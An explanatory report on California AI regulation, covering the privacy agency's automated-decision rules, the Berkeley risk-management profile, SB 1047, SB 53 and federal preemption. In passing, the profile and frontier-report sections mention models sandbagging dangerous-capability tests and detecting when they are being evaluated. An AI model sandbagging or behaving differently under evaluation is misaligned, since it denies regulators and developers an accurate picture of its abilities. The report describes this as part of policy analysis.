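Jeffrey Worthe, another board member, gave an example of how the final rules work. Someone applies for a truck-driving job at a large transport company and ticks a box disclosing a drink-driving conviction. The company's software rejects the application before anyone reads it.

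Hiring is a significant decision, and no human was involved, so the ADMT rules apply. The company must tell applicants in advance that it uses the software. If the rejected applicant asks, the company must also explain how the software used their information and what the outcome was.

The applicant may still be unable to opt out. The final rules let an employer refuse if it uses the software only to assess whether people can do the job, and the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A transport company could argue that a drink-driving conviction is relevant to driving a truck. Employers can also refuse if they let applicants appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision.

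Now suppose that the software only recommends rejection, and a recruiter makes the decision. The recruiter understands what the recommendation means, reads the whole application and notices that the conviction is twenty years old. They can invite the applicant to an interview despite the recommendation. The company then owes the applicant no ADMT notice, explanation or opt-out, even if the recruiter follows the recommendation. The draft rules could still have applied if the recommendation was a key factor in the recruiter's choice.

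If the recruiter just clicks "reject" on a list of names, the rules still apply to the company. But the applicant will struggle to know which kind of review took place. The company judges for itself whether its reviewers meet the standard, and if it decides they do, it does not have to send the notice that might have prompted the applicant to ask. Enforcement will therefore depend heavily on the agency's own investigations.

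### Nonnecke's part in the decision

At the next meeting, on 1 May 2025, Nonnecke asked whether SB 468 would leave out AI systems that the state builds itself, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Reporter's Transcript of Proceedings* (2025). The bill, then in the state legislature, would have required organisations to secure high-risk AI systems that handle personal information.

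The question relates to a gap in the privacy law. Kristen Anderson, a lawyer at the agency, had explained in April that the law covers businesses but not the state's own use of automated systems. A bill with the same limit would have left out software used by public bodies, whose decisions people often cannot avoid by going elsewhere.

Nonnecke already knew the subject through Berkeley's Policy Lab, which had held a briefing at the state Capitol on government use of AI. As in her complaint about AB 730, she asked whether the law had left out an organisation that played a large part in the problem.

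The board adopted the regulations by 5 votes to 0 on 24 July 2025, and the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) transcript lists Nonnecke among the five members present. She expressed doubt about a three-year timeline for audits but voted for the package. Her vote makes her jointly responsible for the final rules, although in April the other four members had already worked out the compromise on human involvement and the decision to drop advertising.

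### Reactions and legal status

Tom Kemp, the agency's executive director, told the July meeting that the agency was proposing the strongest rules in the country on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. Privacy groups called the final version weak. They had good reason to be disappointed, because the board had removed whole categories of use and let companies avoid the ADMT rules through human review. But the review standard is demanding as written. A company that follows it has to pay trained staff to reconsider the software's results, which may help applicants more than a notice would.

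Business groups still called the rules costly. In April, Mactaggart had cited the agency's own estimate that the draft would impose $3.5 billion in costs and eliminate 98,000 jobs in California in the early years. The estimates were very uncertain, and Worthe complained that the long-term ones for the state economy ranged from a loss of $30 billion to a gain of $280 billion.

Urban said that most of the expected cost came from annual cybersecurity audits, which the privacy law itself requires. Risk assessments accounted for about $207 million in the first year, or roughly 6% of the $3.5 billion. Cutting back the ADMT rules could therefore remove only a small part of the cost, while giving up much of what the privacy groups had wanted.

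California's Office of Administrative Law, which reviews state regulations, approved the package in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses already using ADMT for significant decisions had another year to comply. As of early December 2026, no employer had yet been required to offer an applicant the new opt-out.

Nonnecke no longer sits on the board, though she was still a member at its meeting on 26 September 2025 (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025). In January 2026, Rivas appointed Nicole Ozer, a former head of the technology and civil liberties programme at the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California. Smalley reported in *California privacy agency appoints surveillance expert to board* that Ozer was replacing Nonnecke. Laird told the board in April 2025 that it could restore the deleted provisions later. Any decision to do so would now fall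 to Ozer and the other members.

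## Advice on rules for the most capable AI models

The privacy board's regulations govern companies that use software to make decisions about people, while other rules apply to companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Nonnecke and Newman helped write voluntary guidance for frontier model companies, and both reviewed the draft of a report that contributed to California's first law on frontier models. Nonnecke has since joined an organisation that wants states to stay free to pass such laws.

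### The Berkeley risk-management profile

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote its AI Risk Management Framework for all kinds of AI systems. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts the framework for companies that develop large general-purpose models. Six of the eight authors came from CLTC's AI Security Initiative, and only Nonnecke came from the Policy Lab.

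The framework divides the work into four functions, which the profile keeps:

- **Govern:** set the company's policies on AI risk and decide who is responsible for what.
- **Map:** identify what could go wrong, given who will use the system and how.
- **Measure:** test the system and rate how trustworthy it is.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with first, and whether to avoid, reduce or accept each one.

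Suppose a company is developing a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Under "map", the company records this as a foreseeable misuse and judges whether the harm could be catastrophic. It also decides in advance how much risk it will tolerate. For example, it might require that the model not give a beginner substantial help beyond what is already public. Under "measure", a red team, whose job is to attack the model, tries to make it give that help. If nobody yet knows how to measure a risk, the company still has to keep track of it.

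Under "manage", the company uses the results to make a go/no-go decision before each major stage of development or release. If the model is over the limit, the company should stop. Barrett and colleagues quote NIST's advice to stop both building and releasing such a system "in a safe manner" until the risks are under control. The company could then add safeguards, or plan a release to only a few users, and test again. Under "govern", it tells regulators, customers and the public about the risk, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

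The weak point is that the company sets its own limit, so a company with a lenient one could follow every step and still release a dangerous model. The tests can also be misleading, because a model may do worse on a test of dangerous abilities than it could. The current version covers this problem, called sandbagging, more fully than the first.

That version, 1.1, dates from January 2025 and appears to be the latest, although CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* called it the first annual update. The authors tested a draft themselves on new general-purpose models. They also matched the guidance to the European Union's AI Act and the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Their trial suggests that people who know the guidance well can apply it, but does not show that a developer would delay a model because of it.

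In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, published in Tech Policy Press, the profile's team called for governments to make such voluntary standards mandatory for developers and to give regulators enough authority and resources to enforce them.

### The veto of SB 1047

California came close to doing this in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors every year and take reasonable care to prevent disasters. The state attorney general could have sued developers that failed to comply. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the profile, directs the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill.

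Supporters said the leading companies had already promised to test for such dangers, so the bill would mostly make them keep that promise. Opponents objected to holding developers responsible for what other people did with a model. They expected companies to stop releasing models that anyone can download and modify, which university researchers and start-ups depend on.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 for different reasons. He argued that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous, and that its rules did not depend on whether a model was used in a risky setting.

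### The California report

The same month, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to advise the state on AI. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which takes no position on any bill.

Bommasani and colleagues thought lawmakers should not wait for a disaster, just as people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous harm without watching one explode. But they accepted that the evidence on the worst risks from AI was incomplete, and that experts disagreed about whether those risks were months or decades away. They therefore favoured laws that make companies reveal more, so that later laws can be based on better evidence.

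Bommasani and colleagues based their case for outside checks partly on the history of tobacco companies, which suppressed independent research, and oil companies, which misrepresented what they knew about climate change. They added that AI companies may not have the same motives, and that many had published their own safety plans.

They also thought that the evidence had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists on one test. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The Berkeley profile recommends this kind of decision, although Anthropic was applying its own policy. Models could also often detect that they were being evaluated, which was a problem for anyone relying on tests.

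### What SB 53 adopted

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. SB 53 keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

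| Recommendation in the California report | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Companies publish more about their safety practices and testing | Yes. Large developers publish a safety framework, and release reports on new models |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for employees who report safety violations |
| A system for reporting harmful events | In part. Developers report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
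| Independent evaluation, with legal protection for the evaluators | Mostly no. Large developers say how far they used outside evaluators, but need not use any |
| Thresholds that can change with the technology | In part. A state department recommends changes, but the legislature has to make them |

The incident rule is much narrower than the report's idea of monitoring harms once a product is in use. It covers only critical safety incidents, which do not include an AI system unfairly refusing someone a mortgage, the kind of harm that Dai's reporting database would be used to find. A developer normally has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

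The larger gap is in verification. Bommasani and colleagues wanted California to trust companies but check their claims. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, earlier proposals included third-party audits and a "kill switch", but the final law has neither. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking the framework it published, but without audits the state will often have to depend on whistleblowers to learn of violations.

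SB 53 gives voluntary standards some legal weight by requiring a large developer's framework to explain how the company uses national and international standards. NIST's framework is an obvious one to include. The Berkeley profile could help a company write that explanation, though the law does not require anyone to follow the profile.

The report probably influenced the law. Wiener's bill began in early 2025 with whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster, and he added the main transparency duties in July, after the final report came out. The law's findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), cite the report by name. But others also pushed for the bill. The California Legislature's analysis lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as its sponsors, and the first two had also sponsored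 SB 1047.

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Anthropic endorsed it. Industry groups that opposed it said safety rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. Supporters of SB 1047 could fairly complain that companies still choose their own limits on risk.

SB 53 also has the flaw Newsom found in SB 1047, since it too selects models by size. The legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. This could happen soon because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, developers need less and less computing power to reach a given level of performance. The main difference between the bills is that a wrong threshold does less harm under SB 53. A company wrongly covered by a disclosure rule has to do some paperwork,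 whereas SB 1047 could have exposed it to a lawsuit over a disaster.

### The Berkeley reviewers

Nonnecke, Newman and David Evan Harris, a Policy Lab affiliate, were among the "initial reviewers" who gave feedback on the draft before its publication in March 2025, according to CITRIS's *Policy Lab affiliates review state's AI working report*. The final report lists 24 such reviewers, including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had supported SB 1047, so the reviewers did not all share Li's view of the bill.

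The list gives names and affiliations but no comments, so it does not show whether any of the three Berkeley reviewers changed the text. None of them was an author, and reviewing a report does not mean endorsing it, let alone a bill on which the report took no position. The profile team's call for mandatory standards is better evidence of what Newman and Nonnecke wanted, but it concerned standards in general, not SB 1047 or SB 53.

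Of the three, Harris has the least clear affiliation. The report lists him under Berkeley's Haas School of Business, while CITRIS lists him under the Policy Lab. He also advised the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, an advocacy group that sponsored AB 2655 and AB 2839, the election deepfake laws that a federal court later struck down. He lobbied for the group's bills as an advocate, but as a reviewer he gave an academic opinion. The report says that it names organisations only to identify people.

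### From briefings to advocacy in Washington

Nonnecke gave briefings in Washington in November 2023, while she still ran the Policy Lab. Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in September 2024 and argued against relying on technology companies to regulate themselves.

In 2025, Nonnecke became senior policy director at Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Congress was then considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and one argument for the ban was that such laws hold the technology back. Her reply, *State-Level AI Laws May Drive Adoption of AI Tools* (Nonnecke, 2025), published on 20 June, compared the number of AI laws in each state with how often people there searched Google for three chatbots.

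States with more laws tended to have more searches. The correlation was 0.42 for ChatGPT, 0.45 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. About 18% to 21% of the variation in searches between states goes along with the number of laws (the square of the correlation). With 50 states, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation this strong.

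California has many AI laws and many technology workers, and its large technology workforce could easily explain both the laws and the searches. Legislators could also be acting because their constituents have started using chatbots. Nonnecke mentions stronger digital infrastructure and more active technology sectors as possible reasons for the correlation, but describes no attempt to adjust for them. She still concludes that state laws do "not hinder" public interest in AI, which a simple correlation cannot establish, because searches might have been even higher without the laws.

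The measurements are also rough. Google reports each chatbot's share of a state's searches, relative to the state where that share is highest, but regular users may open the app without ever searching for it. Counting laws gives a ban on election deepfakes the same weight as a broad law on automated decisions, although the ban would not stop anyone from using ChatGPT to write an email. A much better test would have compared searches before and after a law took effect, in states that passed one and in similar states that did not.

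Much of the dispute was outside the scope of any study of chatbot use, because companies complained mainly about the cost of building and selling products under many different laws. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

### Preemption since 2025

Supporters of preemption soon tried again. In November, Alvarez (2025) reported in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill, but that attempt also failed. President Trump, who had demanded "one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes, issued an executive order in December. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

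The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says a president cannot cancel state laws by order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC made the same objection in July 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules could implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act. But a lawsuit can pressure a state without a ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the Colorado law, and Colorado replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had decided.

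The basic case for preemption is that companies sell AI nationwide and should not need 50 compliance plans. Small firms have the fewest lawyers, and a trade association for app makers told S&P Global that a patchwork of state laws would impose heavy costs on them. Even Bommasani and colleagues, who favoured state action, thought California should align its rules with those elsewhere.

Brad Carson, ARI's president, argues that states have filled the gap while Congress stalled. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have preempted state laws. Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor into a ceiling, according to ArcaMax, and ARI ran advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose preemption. Some supporters of preemption also saw that they would have to bargain. *Compromise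 Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argued that preemption would take a bipartisan deal even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte promising developers "clear rules of the road". In several ways the bill is stronger than SB 53. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists these duties and powers:

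- Large developers would need an independent audit every year.
- The very largest would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier, with access to unredacted records at any time.
- The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 90 days at a time.

In exchange, states could not impose new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as targets. The proposal would not block laws on how businesses use AI, so California's ADMT regulations would probably remain in force.

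This doesn't fit well with the argument about small firms. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, while the bill would leave in place many of the laws that worry small businesses. The better argument for the bill is that it would add the independent checks California left out. The risk is that Congress might not update it for years, during which the states could not act in those three areas.

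On 19 November 2026, Trahan proposed a way around this that she calls "floor preemption". The federal law would override state laws that protect people less than it does, but leave more protective ones in place. That would meet Carson's main objection, but somebody would have to decide which law is more protective. This could be hard if, for example, a state required faster incident reports than the federal law but from fewer companies.

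As of early December 2026, Congress has passed none of these proposals, and SB 53 remains in force. Democrats take control of the House in January. Unless the FRONTIER Act passes before then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
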